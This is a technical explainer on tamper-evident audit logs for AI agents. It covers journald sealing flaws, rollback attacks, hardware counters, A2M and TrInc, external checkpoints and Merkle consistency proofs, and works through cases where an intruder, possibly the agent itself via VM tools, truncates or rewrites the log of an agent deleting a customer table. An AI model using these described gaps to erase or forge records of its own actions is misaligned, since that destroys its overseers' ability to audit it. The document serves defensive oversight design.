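These attacks change how to read the performance results in Ma and Tsudik's paper. On a 2008 laptop, they measured three signature schemes:

| Scheme | Time to sign one entry and update the key | Time to verify 10,000 entries | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM-FssAgg | 5.55 ms | 21 s | Hartung recovers the signing key |
| AR-FssAgg | 11.66 ms | 81 s | Hartung recovers the signing key |
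| BLS-FssAgg | 30.00 ms | 331 s | Hartung reports no attack |

The attacks break the two faster schemes. Hartung describes the third as provably secure under a standard assumption, although its public key grows with the number of key changes it supports. The busy agent in Sharif's estimate writes 10,000 entries a day, and signing them would have taken that laptop about five minutes, so the slower scheme is still practical. The attacks don't affect the MAC version of the running tag, which uses only hashes and MACs.

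### Sealing in journald

Many Linux systems already include a form of forward-secure logging. It is an optional sealing feature in journald, the logging service in the systemd software suite, and an administrator turns it on by setting up keys. In 2023, Dörre and Ottenhues, in *Secure Logging in between Theory and Practice*, tested version 252 and found that an intruder could shorten a sealed log without causing verification to fail.

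journald divides time into fixed periods, for example of 15 minutes. When a period ends, it appends a seal, which is a MAC over everything since the previous seal, and then replaces the key. The administrator keeps a verification key on another machine. The method of generating keys lets the verifier jump straight to the key for any period without computing all the earlier ones, which saves time on a log that covers months.

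The documentation's only promise is that sealing "may be used to protect journal files from unnoticed alteration". Dörre and Ottenhues think a user would expect that an intruder who arrives after a period has ended can't change, delete or truncate that period's messages without verification raising an alarm. Even this guarantee does not cover the current period. At 10,000 entries a day, spread evenly, a 15-minute period would contain about 104 agent actions.

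The guarantee of completeness failed because journald didn't seal every period. If nothing was logged during a period, journald changed the key but wrote no seal, so a period whose entries had been deleted looked the same as a quiet one. An intruder could remove sealed periods and let journald continue sealing, and the log would still pass verification. This flaw is listed as CVE-2023-31438. Dörre and Ottenhues point out that quiet periods are rare on a running machine, so a gap should look suspicious to a person even if the software accepts it.

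They recommended writing a seal for every period, including the empty ones. An intruder who deletes old seals can't recreate them, because the keys are gone, and the verifier can tell from the clock how many seals there should be. This partly answers Ma and Tsudik's objection to logging at a fixed rate, since the machine only has to write one small seal per period and can still write ordinary entries whenever events occur. If a computer has been asleep, it could write a single seal that states how many periods the seal covers.

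A second gap came from the extra seal that journald wrote when it stopped in the middle of a period. This seal used the same key as the final seal, and nothing identified which one was last. Dörre and Ottenhues suggested either marking the final seal or dropping the extra ones. With the changes, logs from an unpatched version might fail the stricter check if they lack a seal for a quiet period.

The administrator still has to check when the log ends. journald's verifier reports the time up to which the log is sealed, and Dörre and Ottenhues considered an attack unsuccessful if it made that time earlier. A log that ends at noon on a machine that ran until midnight may pass every cryptographic check, so the administrator has to notice the missing twelve hours.

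The most serious flaw they found let an intruder with the current key not only truncate the log but also alter old entries and reseal them. The verifier checked whether a key had sealed entries newer than its period, but didn't check for older ones. The fix adds the missing check to the verifier without changing the log format. The third flaw let an intruder hide entries from some filtered views of the log, although the entries remained in the file.

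Dörre and Ottenhues reported all this to the systemd security contact in January 2023. By their account, the maintainers replied in March that none of the findings was a security vulnerability, then stopped responding a few days later without taking further action. The documentation is vague enough that what the feature promised is debatable, but protection from "unnoticed alteration" seems to mean little if an intruder can rewrite last week's entries and pass verification.

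The failures came from checks that the surrounding software didn't make, not from the underlying cryptography. Dörre and Ottenhues sketch a proof that a corrected design detects changes and truncation up to the last period that ended before the break-in, as long as its key generator and MAC are secure.

### Fast loggers in the kernel

Forward security protects an entry only after the logger has authenticated it. Many logging systems hold entries in memory before processing them, so a fast intruder can delete the newest ones before the logger authenticates them. In *Sealing the Window*, Mishra and Sekar tested the three fastest of 15 recent Linux exploits that give an ordinary user full control of the machine. These took 8, 10 and 15 milliseconds from launch to killing the logger. Under heavy load, the common loggers auditd and sysdig were 1 to 10 seconds behind.

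KennyLoggings and its successor QuickLog2 close this gap by computing a MAC for each entry inside the operating system's kernel as the event happens, using a new key each time. In Mishra and Sekar's tests, benchmarks on one processor core took about 6 to 10 times as long with these loggers as with no logger, and on eight cores about 30 times as long. The original papers had reported a slowdown of around 10 percent. Mishra and Sekar got similar figures when they reduced the number of events to the levels in those papers, so the difference is mostly due to workload. Each system also works with only one old version of the Linux kernel.

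Mishra and Sekar's system, WinSeal, runs on standard Linux distributions. The earlier systems computed MACs one after another, so extra cores had to wait. WinSeal gives each entry a sequence number and uses the key for that number, so the cores can compute MACs in parallel. This added 5.5 percent to the running time, and logging with all protections added 15 percent in total. The designers ran these benchmarks themselves, though they deliberately used heavy loads.

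These loggers record system calls, the low-level requests that programs make to the operating system, and the benchmarks produced tens or hundreds of thousands of them per second. An agent's own audit trail grows far more slowly. At 10,000 entries a day, it gains one about every nine seconds, so its logger can easily authenticate each entry before the action goes ahead. Speed becomes a concern if the operator also wants to record every system call that the agent's commands cause.

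Because the keys are numbered, WinSeal can also verify later entries if one goes missing, for example because the machine was overloaded. The administrator can then decide whether to treat the gap as an attack. But each entry still has a separate MAC, and the design that Mishra and Sekar describe has no running tag. If an intruder deletes the last thousand entries and logging continues, the jump in sequence numbers exposes the deletion. If the intruder also stops the logger, the remaining entries are a valid prefix and all their MACs match. Mishra and Sekar's claim that any change to the log will be detected therefore holds only if the verifier knows which sequence number the log had reached or treats the lack of new entries as an alarm.

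Even perfect detection doesn't recover the missing entries. With a running tag in case A, the investigator would know that something was wrong with the log but wouldn't learn about the web page, the wider access or the customer table. Mishra and Sekar point out that analysts in this position have to assume that the intruder compromised everything on the machine. They may also be unable to fix the vulnerability that let the intruder in. Mishra and Sekar see deterrence as the main benefit of detection, because an intruder may choose to leave traces that might go unread rather than delete them and be certain to raise an alarm. Deterrence works less well against an intruder who mainly wants to keep a technique secret, and it depends on someone running the verifier regularly.

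WinSeal therefore also sends entries to a remote server that accepts new records but doesn't let the machine change old ones. In the tests, entries typically stayed on the machine for 0.7 to 5 milliseconds, and always for less than 10, so the 8-millisecond exploit would usually have been too slow to delete the entries recording its start. If the network fails, entries collect on the machine, and an intruder can delete any that haven't reached the server.

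## What if the attacker restores an older copy of the whole system?

If an attacker restores an older copy of the whole logging machine, the running tag gives no protection, because the copy contains a tag and a key that match the shorter log. Such copies are common, and include backups, disk images and snapshots of virtual machines. A virtual machine is a computer that runs as software on another computer, and a snapshot is a saved copy of its disk and sometimes its memory.

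### Rewinding the eight-entry log

Suppose a backup program copies the machine just after the logger has recorded e4, computed *μ*₄ (the running tag for four entries) and replaced the key *A*₄ with *A*₅. The backup holds e1 to e4, *μ*₄ and *A*₅. After e8, the attacker restores the backup and presents its log. The verifier recomputes the tag from *A*₁, gets *μ*₄ and accepts the log, so case A succeeds without the attacker forging a MAC or reversing a hash.

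The attack in Case C also succeeds. The logger had erased *A*₅, but restoring the backup brings it back. The attacker can then write e5′ to e8′ with valid MACs and fold them into a correct running tag. The attacker can even add a valid closing record, having derived every later key from *A*₅. The seals for quiet periods that Dörre and Ottenhues recommended also fail, because the attacker can use a restored sealing key to produce all the missing seals.

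Case B requires a copy made between e6 and e7. An attacker who has only the existing backups can roll the log back only to the times of those backups, but an attacker who controls the host can take a snapshot at any time. The cloud provider's staff and the customer's administrators often have that power, and so does an agent with access to the tools that manage virtual machines.

Someone can also rewind the log by accident. After the agent deletes the customer table in e7, the obvious repair is to restore last night's backup. If the log is on the same disk, this also removes the record of the incident.

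### Why encryption and sealed storage do not help

*Memoir*, by Parno, Lorch and colleagues, describes the old state in a rollback attack as internally consistent and cryptographically sound. It came from the logger, and nobody has changed it since. It lacks only freshness, meaning that it isn't the latest version. Encryption and MACs don't help, because an old copy still decrypts correctly and its MACs still verify.

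Sealed storage alone does not prevent this attack either. It is a feature of trusted execution environments (TEEs), which use the processor to isolate a program from the rest of the machine, including its administrator. Intel's SGX, for example, isolates part of a program in an enclave, which can seal data by encrypting it under a key that only the same enclave on the same processor can obtain. If an attacker replaces today's sealed file with last week's, the enclave decrypts it without any error. In *SGX enclaves*, a thread on Intel's discussion board, Sam5 asked whether sealed data came with any guarantee of freshness, and Intel's staff acknowledged that the processor does not directly provide one.

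Newer TEEs, such as Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, protect a whole virtual machine, so customers can move existing software into one without changing it. *Rollbaccine* (Chu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) points out that these confidential virtual machines protect memory but leave the disk open to rollback. It defines a rollback attack as one after which disk reads "only reflect a prefix of prior operations", which resembles the prefix argument for hash chains.

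A running virtual machine can detect a rollback by comparing the disk with hashes in its protected memory. An attacker can avoid detection by crashing the machine, which clears the memory, and then restoring the old disk. Chu and colleagues argue that the restarted software can't distinguish this attack from an ordinary crash.

### A counter that cannot go backwards

One remedy is to keep a small piece of state where a restore can't reach it. A monotonic counter is a number that software can increase but never decrease or reset. Many computers have one in their Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a separate security chip. To write an entry, the logger does the following:

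1. It increases the counter by one and reads the new value, *c*.
2. It writes the entry to disk with *c* inside the authenticated data.

To check the log after a restart, the logger or a verifier does the following:

1. It reads the value stored with the newest entry.
2. It reads the counter and rejects the log if the two values differ.

If the attacker restores the copy saved after e4, the newest entry contains 4 while the counter reads 8. The counter must be stored where the restore can't change it. A virtual TPM is software that imitates a TPM chip, and its memory may be an ordinary file that is restored with the rest of the system. *SvTPM* (2019) therefore moves the values that must never be rolled back, such as the number of failed password attempts, into a hardware counter.

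If the power fails after the machine increases the counter to 9 but before it saves the ninth entry, no copy of the log contains a 9. Parno and colleagues note that a program using this check would then never run again. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017) describes the same failure as a false accusation, since the check reports a rollback even though the server is honest and no rollback happened.

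Saving the entry first avoids the deadlock, but a power failure could then leave the log one entry ahead of the counter, so the check would have to allow that. An attacker could cut the power after the entry is saved but before the counter increases, then delete or replace that entry, and the log would still pass the check.

Counters are also slow, and they wear out. Parno and colleagues tested three TPMs for *Memoir* (2011). Increasing a counter took 30 to 68 milliseconds, but one chip allowed it only every 3.55 seconds and another every 4.12 seconds. The TPM's general-purpose permanent memory took 34 to 82 milliseconds per write and was expected to last about 100,000 writes. An agent that logs 10,000 entries a day, with one write per entry, would reach that limit in ten days. *Speicher* (2019) calls SGX's own counters extremely slow and says they wear out within days. Intel's support article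 *Unable to find Alternatives to Monotonic Counter Application Programming Interfaces (APIs)*, last reviewed in August 2021, adds that recent SGX development kits for Linux don't include the counter functions.

*CRISP* (2024) instead uses the protected memory block in some flash storage chips, which has a counter with lower latency and a much longer life. Another option is to use the counter less often. *Trust Management as a Service* (2020) describes a service that increases its counter when it starts rather than at every update. At startup, the service requires the counter to match the version number in its database, then increases the counter before accepting requests. Any copy of the database made while the service is running is therefore one behind the counter and fails the next startup check.

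*Authenticated Key-Value Stores with Hardware Enclaves* (2019) suggests saving a hash of the data at an interval the administrator chooses. With one write per hundred entries, the TPM memory in the example would last about 1,000 days, but an attacker could remove up to 99 of the newest entries without causing a mismatch.

### Binding the count to the content

A count alone does not detect the rollback if the attacker can use the restored keys. After going back to e4, the attacker has *A*₅ and can write four substitute entries numbered 5 to 8. The log then has eight entries, which matches the counter's value of 8. An enclave can prevent this by keeping its keys sealed and refusing to start from a stale state. Otherwise, the trusted device has to commit to the log's content as well as its length.

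Chun, Maniatis and colleagues (2007), in *Attested Append-Only Memory*, propose a device, A2M, that keeps a small log of its own. The logger submits the hash of each entry, *x*, and the device gives it the next number, *n*, and updates a digest of the whole history:

*d*ₙ = H(*n* ‖ *x* ‖ *d*ₙ₋₁).

The device has no command to replace an existing entry. Its "truncate" command removes only the oldest entries, to save space. To check a log, the verifier sends a nonce, a random number it has never used before, and asks for the end of the log. The device signs the nonce together with the latest number, hash and digest. The signed nonce shows that the answer is new, so the attacker can't replay the answer the device gave after e4. In the example, the device reports eight entries, so the restored log fails the check in case A. It also fails in case C, because the number matches but the digest doesn't.

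A2M's "advance" command, which skips numbers, is unsuitable for audit trails because it takes the previous digest from the caller instead of using the stored one. A dishonest logger could use it to add a ninth entry whose digest fits a false history of the first eight. Chun and colleagues warn in a footnote that, because of this command, logs with the same latest digest may still differ in earlier entries, and that a changed interface could prevent this. An audit trail doesn't need to skip numbers, so its device can leave the command out.

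*TrInc* (Levin, Douceur and colleagues) reduces the device to little more than a counter and a secret key. The log stays in ordinary storage. For each entry, the logger sends the device a hash and a new counter value. The device checks that the counter would not go down, signs the hash with the old and new values, and then updates the counter. It never signs two hashes for the same increase of the counter. After restoring the copy from e4, the attacker can't get a signature for a substitute fifth entry, because the device already used that counter value for the real e5. A verifier can send a nonce to learn the current value and then demand signed entries covering every value up to it.

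Levin and colleagues argue that a device can't be much simpler than this. To approve *n* entries, it needs at least log₂ *n* bits of memory, or about 20 bits for a million entries. With less memory, it would be in the same state before two different entries and could approve conflicting histories. TrInc also stores its last few signatures, perhaps ten, so that a logger that loses power before saving one can retrieve it.

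### Recovering after a power failure

*Memoir* solves the deadlock differently. It protects any program that always gives the same result for the same inputs, which could include a logger. The TPM's permanent memory stores a hash chain over all the requests the program has received. Before each request runs, the ordinary software saves the request and the program's current state to disk. The protected program then updates the hash in the TPM, carries out the request and returns its new state.

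Suppose the power fails while the logger is adding e7, after the TPM has been updated. On restart, the ordinary software supplies the state from after e6 and the saved request to log e7. The protected program hashes them together and, if the result matches the value in the TPM, repeats the request. If an attacker supplies a different e7 or an older state, the result doesn't match. Recovery can therefore only reproduce the same log. *Ariadne* (Strackx and Piessens) likewise requires a protected program either to recover its last stored state or to stop when it detects tampering.

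The basic version of *Memoir* still writes to the TPM's permanent memory for every request, which wears it out. Memoir-Opt keeps the changing part of the hash in a TPM register that resets at power-off, and saves it permanently just before shutdown. This requires a battery-backed power supply that warns of a power cut. If an attacker disconnects the supply, the next startup detects that the final save is missing and rejects the state. Parno and colleagues estimate that a TPM would last over 136 years with about one boot a day and two permanent writes per boot.

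| Design | What the trusted hardware stores | What the design assumes | Reported time to add an entry or handle a request |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2M | Recent log entries and a digest of the history | The attacker can't alter the device or its answers | 552 ms on a smartcard |
| TrInc | Counters, keys and a few recent signatures | The maker gives each device a unique identity, and its key stays secret | 188 ms on the same smartcard |
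| Memoir-Basic | A key and a hash of the request history | The protected program is correct and predictable, and the attacker can't read the processor's memory | 76 ms added to each request |
| Memoir-Opt | The same, with part of the hash in a temporary register | The same, plus a backup power supply | 59 ms added to each request |

Levin and colleagues, who designed the faster of the two smartcard systems, measured both and wrote the A2M implementation themselves. The *Memoir* figures come from a PC with a TPM, so they are not directly comparable with the smartcard figures. The Memoir-Opt prototype also lacked the part that would trigger the final save when the operating system crashed. All four designs are fast enough for an agent that logs an entry about every nine seconds.

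### Counters shared between machines

A hardware counter belongs to one machine, but cloud providers move virtual machines between servers. *Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management* (2025) addresses this by carrying the old counter value to the new server and adding it to a counter there that starts at zero. If the old value doesn't load correctly, the program stops.

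A group of machines can also hold the counter together. ROTE, a 2017 design, does this with enclaves on different machines. With five machines, for example, the logger waits until four have stored a new value, and after a restart it reads the counter from four and uses the highest value. Any two groups of four share at least three machines, so an attacker would have to rewind at least three to hide the latest value. An operator who controls all five can still do that. *CRISP* describes ROTE as faster than hardware counters but its complexity as an obstacle to wide use.

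The recent *Rollbaccine* system applies the same idea to cloud disks. It copies every disk write to another machine and restores lost data from there after a rollback. It works below the file system, so applications need no changes. Chu and colleagues distinguish detecting a rollback, which may still leave the data lost, from resisting one, which lets the software continue with the data it should have had. An investigator would prefer resistance because it would bring back e5 to e8.

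In three of its four main benchmarks, *Rollbaccine* added at most 19 percent overhead. In the fourth, a simulated mail server that constantly forces data to disk, throughput fell by 71 percent and delays grew 2.7-fold. A careful logger also forces each entry to disk. Otherwise, an attacker could crash the machine before the entry gets there, and *Rollbaccine* doesn't count that loss as a rollback. But the added delay hardly matters for an agent's audit trail.

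*Rollbaccine* protects against a host that restores an old disk, but not against someone inside the virtual machine who deletes the last lines of the log. The system copies that deletion because it is an ordinary disk write.

*CVM-Store* (2026) confirms that confidential virtual machines still lack monotonic counters and need a trusted outside party to verify that stored data is current. It groups storage operations into epochs and registers each completed epoch with that party. The host can roll storage back to the last registered epoch. A crash loses at most one epoch if the system waits for each registration, or two if it keeps working during registration.

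An attacker can also roll back the program instead of its data. *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (2026) describes attackers who reinstall an old version with known flaws so they can reach the data sealed under it. An outdated logger could expose its keys this way, so the system has to reject old software versions as well as old state.

### What the device confirms

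A correct answer from a device such as A2M or TrInc shows that the log contains everything the device has signed up to that moment, in the same order. It does not show that the entries are true or that the logger submitted an entry for every action. If an attacker takes over the logger after e6 and has it record e7 as the deletion of a test table, the device will sign the false entry because it receives only a hash.

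The verifier also has to know in advance which device and counter belong to the log. Both A2M and TrInc can hold several logs or counters, so a dishonest operator could start a new one, record a harmless history and present that instead. Chun and colleagues therefore treat the device's key and the log's identifier as part of the machine's identity, which verifiers learn during setup.

The device's protection also depends on where it runs. Chun and colleagues consider five ways to build A2M, including as a separate virtual machine or as part of the software that manages virtual machines. All five can withstand an attacker who has taken over only the application, but just two can also withstand a malicious operator: tamper-resistant hardware and a separate service run by someone trustworthy.

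Finally, the verifier must be able to reach the device, but a regulator may receive an agent's log months after the operator has shut down the machine that produced it. A signed response stored with the log shows that the device once attested to those entries, but without a fresh nonce it can't show that no later entries existed.

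## How does a checkpoint held elsewhere reveal a cut?

A verifier can compare the log with a checkpoint held elsewhere, which an attacker on the logging machine can't change. If the log has fewer entries than the checkpoint recorded, or if the entries the checkpoint covers no longer produce the recorded hash, someone has altered the log. Restoring an old copy of the machine doesn't help the attacker, because it doesn't change the checkpoint. A regulator who arrives months later can still ask the holder for the checkpoint, even if the logging machine no longer exists.

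The holder receives the checkpoint without the entries, so a company can anchor its agent's log with an outsider without disclosing what the agent did.

### What a checkpoint contains

| Field | Value in the example | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Log identity | The coding agent's log | The operator can claim that the checkpoint belongs to a different log |
| Entry count | 6 | The verifier can't tell how many entries are missing, and some proofs become ambiguous |
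| Head or Merkle root | h6 | An attacker can replace the tail with the right number of false entries |
| Time | Just after e6 | The verifier can't tell a recent checkpoint from an old one |
| Signature | The logger's | An outsider can submit a false checkpoint, or the holder can invent one |

A checkpoint needs to identify its log because different logs can start with the same entries. If two agents begin with an identical "session started" entry, their logs have the same count and hash at that point. If a checkpoint didn't name its log, an operator who had cut that log could claim the checkpoint came from the other agent. *tlog checkpoint*, a specification for public append-only logs, therefore includes a line that names the log.

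In a hash chain, a saved head can reveal a cut even without an entry count. *aiAuthZ* can return just the current head, which operators can copy to storage that doesn't allow changes. A verifier who has kept h6 can recompute the chain from the start and look for that value. In case A it never appears, so the verifier rejects the log, but can't tell whether it was cut or rewritten, or how many entries are gone.

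In a Merkle tree, the number of entries also determines the tree's shape. Without that number, the verifier would have to rebuild the root for every possible length. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) proposes anchoring roots at known entry counts, so that a verifier can see when a log has too few entries.

A checkpoint without a time still sets a minimum length for the log, but the verifier can't tell how old that minimum is. The sample checkpoint on pkg.go.dev, the documentation site for the Go programming language, contains only the log's name, its size (923,748 entries) and its root, so it doesn't show when the logger produced it. A time from the logger's own clock is weak evidence if the operator is a suspect, so the holder should also record when each checkpoint arrived.

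Without a signature, anyone who can send data to the holder could submit a false checkpoint. The holder could also invent one that records ten entries and accuse the operator of deleting some. A signature prevents both if the verifier gets the public key from a separate source, as it must for signed entries.

*The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) describes an audit system for AI policy decisions that signs a fuller statement for each batch of records. Besides the root, the count and the signer's key, the statement includes the first and last sequence numbers, the first and last times, the policy in force and the hash of the previous statement. That hash links each statement to the one before it, but these links have the same weakness as links between entries, because an attacker can delete the last batch together with its statement. Signed statements stored beside the log therefore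 can't replace anchoring.

### The verifier's procedure

To check a log against a checkpoint, the verifier does the following:

1. Get the latest checkpoint from its holder, not from whoever supplied the log. Check its signature and the log's identity. Call the recorded count *m*.
2. Count the entries in the log. If there are fewer than *m*, report missing entries and stop.
3. Recompute the head or root over the first *m* entries. If it differs from the recorded one, report that someone has changed this part of the log, and stop.
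4. Check any entries after the *m*-th in the ordinary way, by testing their links, sequence numbers and signatures.

A log that passes still contains the first *m* entries as they stood when the logger made the checkpoint. The later entries are consistent with one another, but more entries may once have followed them. If the later entries have no MACs or signatures, an attacker could also have written them. The verifier's result should therefore include *m* and the checkpoint's time.

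In step 1, the verifier has to treat the checkpoint with the largest count as the "latest", even if another arrived after it. After deleting e5 to e8, an attacker with the logger's signing key can sign a new checkpoint for four entries and send it to the holder. If the holder keeps only the most recent arrival, the verifier compares a log of four entries with a count of four and accepts the log. The holder therefore has to keep the older checkpoints too.

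*tlog checkpoint* partly addresses this problem by forbidding a log to sign two inconsistent checkpoints, meaning two for which nobody can construct a consistency proof from one to the other. The attacker in case C would break this rule by signing a checkpoint for the false eight-entry log. But the first four entries are a prefix of the first six, so a proof from four to six exists, and the rule allows both checkpoints whichever the logger signed first. Whoever keeps the checkpoints therefore also has to check that the entry count never goes down.

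### The three cases with a checkpoint

In the example, the holder has the checkpoint that the logger sent right after e6, with a count of six and the head h6.

| Case | Log that the verifier receives | Entry count | Hash of the first six entries | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | e1 to e4 | 4, too few | Not computed | Rejects |
| B | e1 to e6 | 6, enough | h6, matches | Accepts |
| C | e1 to e4, then e5′ to e8′ | 8, enough | h6′, doesn't match | Rejects |

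Case A fails the count check. The verifier learns that at least two entries are missing, but the checkpoint doesn't contain their text. The checkpoint also doesn't cover e7 and e8, so the verifier can't tell whether the attacker deleted only two entries or many more.

Case B passes because the lost entries came after the checkpoint. The log still has all six entries the checkpoint covers, but the record of the customer table's deletion is gone. The checkpoint's time may still help an investigator. If the database's own records show that someone deleted the table ten minutes after the checkpoint, the agent's log either lost the entry for that deletion or never had one.

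Anything else that depends on a later entry would also expose case B. In *CATP*, for example, a user can request a signed receipt for one of the agent's actions. The receipt comes with a copy of that day's chain up to that action's entry. If the database's owner had kept a receipt for e7, it would show that a log ending at e6 was too short.

In Case C, the log passes the count check because it has eight entries and needs only six. Even a stored count of eight would have matched, because the attacker wrote exactly four substitutes. The log fails the prefix check because its first six entries are now e1 to e4, e5′ and e6′, which hash to h6′ instead of h6. To make them hash to h6, the attacker would have to find two inputs with the same hash. The logger's keys don't help, because the holder already has the original h6.

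The mismatch doesn't show which of the six entries changed. A second checkpoint from just after e4 would match, which would narrow the change to e5 and e6.

An attacker who knew where the checkpoint fell could keep e5 and e6 and replace e7 and e8, and the log would still pass both comparisons. Forward-secure MACs or signatures would prevent this substitution if the attacker arrived after e8 was logged.

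### From six entries to eight with three hashes

The procedure above requires the covered entries. A party that only collects checkpoints usually doesn't have them, and the operator may not want to send them. With a Merkle tree, the logger can instead send a consistency proof, which shows that a new checkpoint extends an old one. The IETF's specification for Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for website certificates, includes such proofs. *Right to History* (2026), which describes a log for AI agents, builds its tree the same way.

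Suppose the logger in the example keeps a Merkle tree and nobody has tampered with the log. The holder has a checkpoint for six entries with the root *R*₆ and now receives one for eight entries with the root *R*₈.

The tree hashes single entries and pairs differently, so nobody can pass one off as the other. An entry's hash is H(0 ‖ *e*ᵢ), and a pair's hash is H(1 ‖ *left* ‖ *right*). At each split, the number of entries in the left branch is the largest power of two smaller than the number being split. Six entries split into four and two, and eight split into four and four.

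The logger sends three hashes, which take 96 bytes with SHA-256:

- *a*, the root of the subtree over e1 to e4;
- *b*, the root of the subtree over e5 and e6;
- *c*, the root of the subtree over e7 and e8.

The holder first rebuilds the old root:

*R*₆ = H(1 ‖ *a* ‖ *b*).

Then the holder rebuilds the new root, starting with its right half, *d*:

*d* = H(1 ‖ *b* ‖ *c*)

*R*₈ = H(1 ‖ *a* ‖ *d*).

If both results match the signed roots, the longer log begins with the same six entries as the shorter one, because both calculations use the same *a* and *b*, and those two hashes cover exactly e1 to e6. The holder can confirm this without seeing any of the entries.

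In case C, the false tree has *b*′ over e5′ and e6′, and *c*′ over e7′ and e8′. If the attacker sends the genuine *b*, the holder computes the correct old root but the wrong new one. If the attacker sends *b*′, the new root matches but the old one doesn't. No single value produces both correct roots unless the attacker can find a hash collision.

The three hashes don't establish how many entries each tree has. According to the Rust documentation on docs.rs for one such verifier, several pairs of sizes can produce the same proof. The equations above also fit a log that grew from three entries to four, with *a* covering e1 and e2, *b* covering e3, and *c* covering e4. They also fit growth from six entries to seven, if *c* is the hash of e7 alone. The holder therefore has to take both counts from the signed checkpoints.

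### Tree and chain costs

A hash chain has no equivalent shortcut. Crosby and Wallach, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, compared chains with trees for an untrusted logger, with outside auditors who collect its signed checkpoints and demand proofs. An auditor of a chain needs every event between an old head and a new one to connect them. With a tree, the proof grows only with the logarithm of the log's length.

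| Task | Hash chain | Crosby and Wallach's tree |
|---|---|---|
| Add an event | Constant work | Work grows with the logarithm of the log's length |
| Show that an old log is a prefix of a new one | Every event between them | 1,200 to 2,500 bytes |
| Prove that one random event is in a log of 80 million | About 800 MB | About 3,100 bytes |

The 800 MB figure is calculated from an average of 40 million intermediate hashes of 20 bytes each. The tree figures come from a working prototype. The range in the second row covers logs that had grown by between about two and two million events, so a million-fold increase in the number of added events only doubled the size of the proof.

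Crosby and Wallach's proofs differ from the three-hash form because they also include the path to the last event in the old log. Their prototype also attached 20 bytes of search data to every 20-byte hash. A plain tree with 32-byte SHA-256 hashes should need about the same space or slightly less.

A chain takes less computation than a tree only when the logger adds an event. Crosby and Wallach think this advantage is short-lived, because every checkpoint must have some chance of being audited, and each audit of a chain has to process all the new links. If a particular checkpoint were certain never to be audited, the logger could alter the events under it. Adding events to the tree took little computation anyway. In the prototype, inserting them took less than 3 percent of the processing time, while signing the checkpoints took 83 percent.

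Crosby and Wallach also examined skip lists, which are chains with extra links that jump over many entries. The designers of one such log had claimed logarithmic proofs for it, but Crosby and Wallach point out that an auditor with no earlier contact would have to read every event to confirm that the extra links were right, which removes the saving.

An agent's audit trail may be small enough for a chain. An auditor of the busy agent in Sharif's estimate could easily download each day's new entries in full. If the chain linked 32-byte hashes of the entries instead of their text, the download would be about 320 kilobytes. Crosby and Wallach accept chains where the volume is low or every auditor already receives every event. A tree is more useful when several outside parties check the log or when its entries are confidential. *Right to History* cites shorter proofs as its reason for choosing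 a tree.

### A test on 600 entries

*CATP*, a September 2026 preprint, tests what a retained checkpoint adds to the local check. The test log had 600 entries, and the auditor held checkpoints taken at entries 200 and 400.

| Log presented to the verifier | Local check | Auditor with the 400-entry checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| All 600 entries | Accepts | Accepts |
| First 550 entries | Accepts | Accepts |
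| First 350 entries | Accepts | Detects the cut |
| All 600, with entry 100 changed | Detects the change | Detects the change |

Both truncated logs passed the local check. The first lost 50 entries from after the last checkpoint, as in case B. The second lost 250, and the auditor detected the cut because the log had only 350 entries left, fewer than the 400 recorded in the checkpoint. From the checkpoint alone, the auditor could tell only that at least 50 entries were missing. An auditor with just the 200-entry checkpoint would have accepted the second log too.

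The test doesn't include case C. In its last row, someone changed one entry without recomputing the links, so the local check had already found the damage. A tail replacement with correct links would have passed the local check, and only comparing the roots could have exposed it. The argument for this comparison is sound, but the experiment doesn't show that CATP's code performs it correctly on a rewritten chain. The test also can't give a detection rate, because it has only four cases with one expected answer each.

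The checkpoint file was 191 or 192 bytes long, depending on the number of digits in the entry count. The median time to prepare one was 169 milliseconds for a log of 1,000 entries, 366 milliseconds for 10,000 and 1,139 milliseconds for 50,000. The time rises because the program verifies the whole chain and rebuilds the tree for each checkpoint. On average, each extra entry adds about 20 microseconds to a fixed time of roughly 180 milliseconds. *CATP* doesn't break down the fixed time, but a different command took about 145 milliseconds on the same computer with no policy to enforce, so program startup probably accounts for much of it.

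A logger can avoid most of the repeated work by storing the hashes of completed subtrees, which never change. Crosby and Wallach's prototype did this and could compute about 15,000 new roots per second. That rate excludes the time to start the program and check the old chain, so it isn't directly comparable with CATP's times. Still, it suggests that computing the root doesn't have to limit how often an agent's logger makes a checkpoint.

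The test also leaves out the overhead of sending the checkpoint anywhere. CATP's released tool prepares the file, but the file stays on the machine unless the operator adds a program to publish it. *BioFirewall* lets operators connect an outside store but doesn't run one, and *aiAuthZ* leaves operators to copy the head elsewhere. Someone who installs any of these tools and does nothing more has no checkpoint outside the system.

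### A proof for logs of any length

Wu and colleagues prove a general result for LoopHarness, their system for limiting what an agent can do when it runs unattended for many rounds. Besides the chain's digest and length, each checkpoint authenticates four running values: a risk score, a count of risky irreversible actions, a count of the more resource-intensive safety checks, and the current level of restrictions on the agent. If an attacker could reset these values, the agent could regain permissions it had lost or exceed its limit on risky actions.

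Their lemma assumes that nobody can forge the MAC, that the agent and untrusted inputs can't reach the key, and that nobody can remove or replace a past checkpoint. Under these assumptions, the system detects any change to the four values, any truncation below a checkpoint that still exists, and the edits that the keyed chain exposes by itself. It detects them the next time it reloads the log, except with negligible probability.

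The proof about truncation relies on the authenticated length in the checkpoint. A log with fewer entries fails the comparison, and an attacker would have to forge a MAC to lower the recorded length. The lemma's wording is slightly loose, because truncation "to a length covered by a retained checkpoint" also describes case B, where the attacker cuts the log to exactly the six entries that the checkpoint covers and the log still passes the comparison. The proof itself correctly requires a "strictly shorter log".

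The lemma applies to logs of any length, and it covers tail replacement by an attacker without the key, which CATP didn't test. But it depends more heavily on its assumptions, including that past checkpoints survive. If the attacker can delete the newest checkpoint along with the entries it covers, the previous checkpoint still matches the shorter log. Assuming that checkpoints survive therefore serves the same purpose as giving them to an outside holder, and a system that keeps them on the agent's own disk would need another reason to assume it. Checkpoints that outsiders verify also need signatures instead of MACs, for the same reason as the entries in a keyed chain.

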